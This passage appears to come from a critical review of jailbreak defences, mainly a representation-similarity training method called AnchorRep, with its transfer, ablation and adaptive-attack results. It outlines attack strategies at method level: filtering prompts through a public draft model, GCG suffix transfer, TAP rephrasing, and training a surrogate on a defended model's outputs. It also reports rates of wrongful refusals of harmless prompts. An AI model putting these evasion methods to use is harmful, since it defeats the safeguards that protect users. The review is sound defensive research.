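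The filter accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as Llama Guard 2. Those prompts were ordinary writing and reasoning tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how the filter handles harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about overdoses. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where accuracy reaches 95% at a threshold of 20%, because the filter's 15% threshold should reject more harmless prompts than a 20% threshold would.

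Cai and colleagues describe an attacker who searches for prompts that break the large model but not the draft model. They didn't run this attack, but they argue that it would be difficult because the two models split text into different tokens, which hinders a gradient search over both. But someone who rewrites prompts in plain language doesn't need gradients. The draft models are public and tiny, so an attacker who knew which one the provider used could run it on their own computer and discard every prompt that broke it. AutoDAN's low transfer rates suggest that many prompts would remain.

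### Training a model away from likely surrogates

If similar internal representations help attacks to transfer, a provider could try to make its model's representations less like those of public models. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, do this by choosing a public model as an "anchor" and training the defended model to represent harmful prompts differently. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, they record in a table K how similar its representations of every pair of prompts are, and then compare the two tables:

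CKA = HSIC(K₁, K₂) / √(HSIC(K₁, K₁) · HSIC(K₂, K₂))

HSIC measures how strongly two such tables are related. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the prompts the same way and 0 if their arrangements are unrelated.

Lowering CKA at full strength ruins ordinary answers, so the training balances it against other goals. One goal is for the model to represent harmful prompts the way it does when it refuses. Others are to keep its representations of harmless prompts, and its answers to them, close to what they were before training. The training uses 30 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones and 200 borderline ones, but no adversarial examples.

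The team tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts with GCG suffixes made on 20 source models. After training, the prompts' success rate was at most 1.1% on each model and zero on two of them. The largest drop was on Mistral-7B, from 36% to 1.1%. Training also made suffixes less effective on requests they weren't made for. On Mistral-7B, their success rate on such requests fell from 51% to 1.8%.

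The gain was smaller on requests from HarmBench, a separate collection. Attack success across the five models fell from 5.3% to 2.7%, mostly because Mistral's rate fell from 11.8% to 2.0%. If the overall figures are plain averages, the rate for the other four models fell from about 3.7% to 2.9%. Wertheizer and colleagues also checked the defended models' apparent failures by hand and removed those with no usable content. If they didn't check the undefended models the same way, the comparison overstates the improvement.

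Training the defence takes 15 to 30 minutes on one processor, though the provider has to tune the strength of the CKA term separately for each model. The finished model runs no slower than before, and its scores on general tests barely change. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose by at most 6.2 points on one test, but by 12.8 points for Vicuna on another. An older defence called Circuit Breakers blocked every transferred attack on Llama-3 but turned 77% of the answers to such prompts into gibberish.

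It is less clear that changing the representations is what stops the transfer. The next table shows the results on Mistral when the team varied only the weight of the CKA term.

| Weight of the CKA term | Transferred attacks that succeeded | Change in wrongful refusals | CKA on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | +32.4 points | 0.576 |
| 0.18 | 0.0% | +76.4 points | 0.541 |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 1.1% | +4.1 points | 0.277 |
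| 1.4 | 0.5% | +49.0 points | 0.198 |

Attacks stopped transferring even when the model was trained without the CKA term, although its representations were then about twice as similar to the anchor's as in the chosen version. In this comparison, the term made the model more usable but no safer. Wertheizer and colleagues also report that the CKA term alone brings attack success close to zero, so apparently either part of the training can block transfer by itself.

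Among models of the same family, adversarial texts transferred more between those with more similar representations (a rank correlation of 0.91). Between models of different families, the correlation was negative (−0.34). This is a problem for the idea that similar representations explain transfer, because an attacker's surrogate will often come from a different family than the target.

Wertheizer and colleagues tested strong adaptive attackers who had the defended model's weights. They ran five kinds of attack on each of the five models. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of the 25 combinations and raised it in none. Some attacks still worked well. TAP, which rephrases the request in readable language, succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-3, compared with 50% without the defence. Attacks that directly alter the model's input numbers succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest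 models, but a customer of an online service can't run these attacks.

An attacker would more likely train a surrogate on the defended model's answers, a method that improved transfer in Angell and colleagues' experiment. The white-box tests don't show whether that surrogate would also learn enough of the altered representations for attacks to transfer again.
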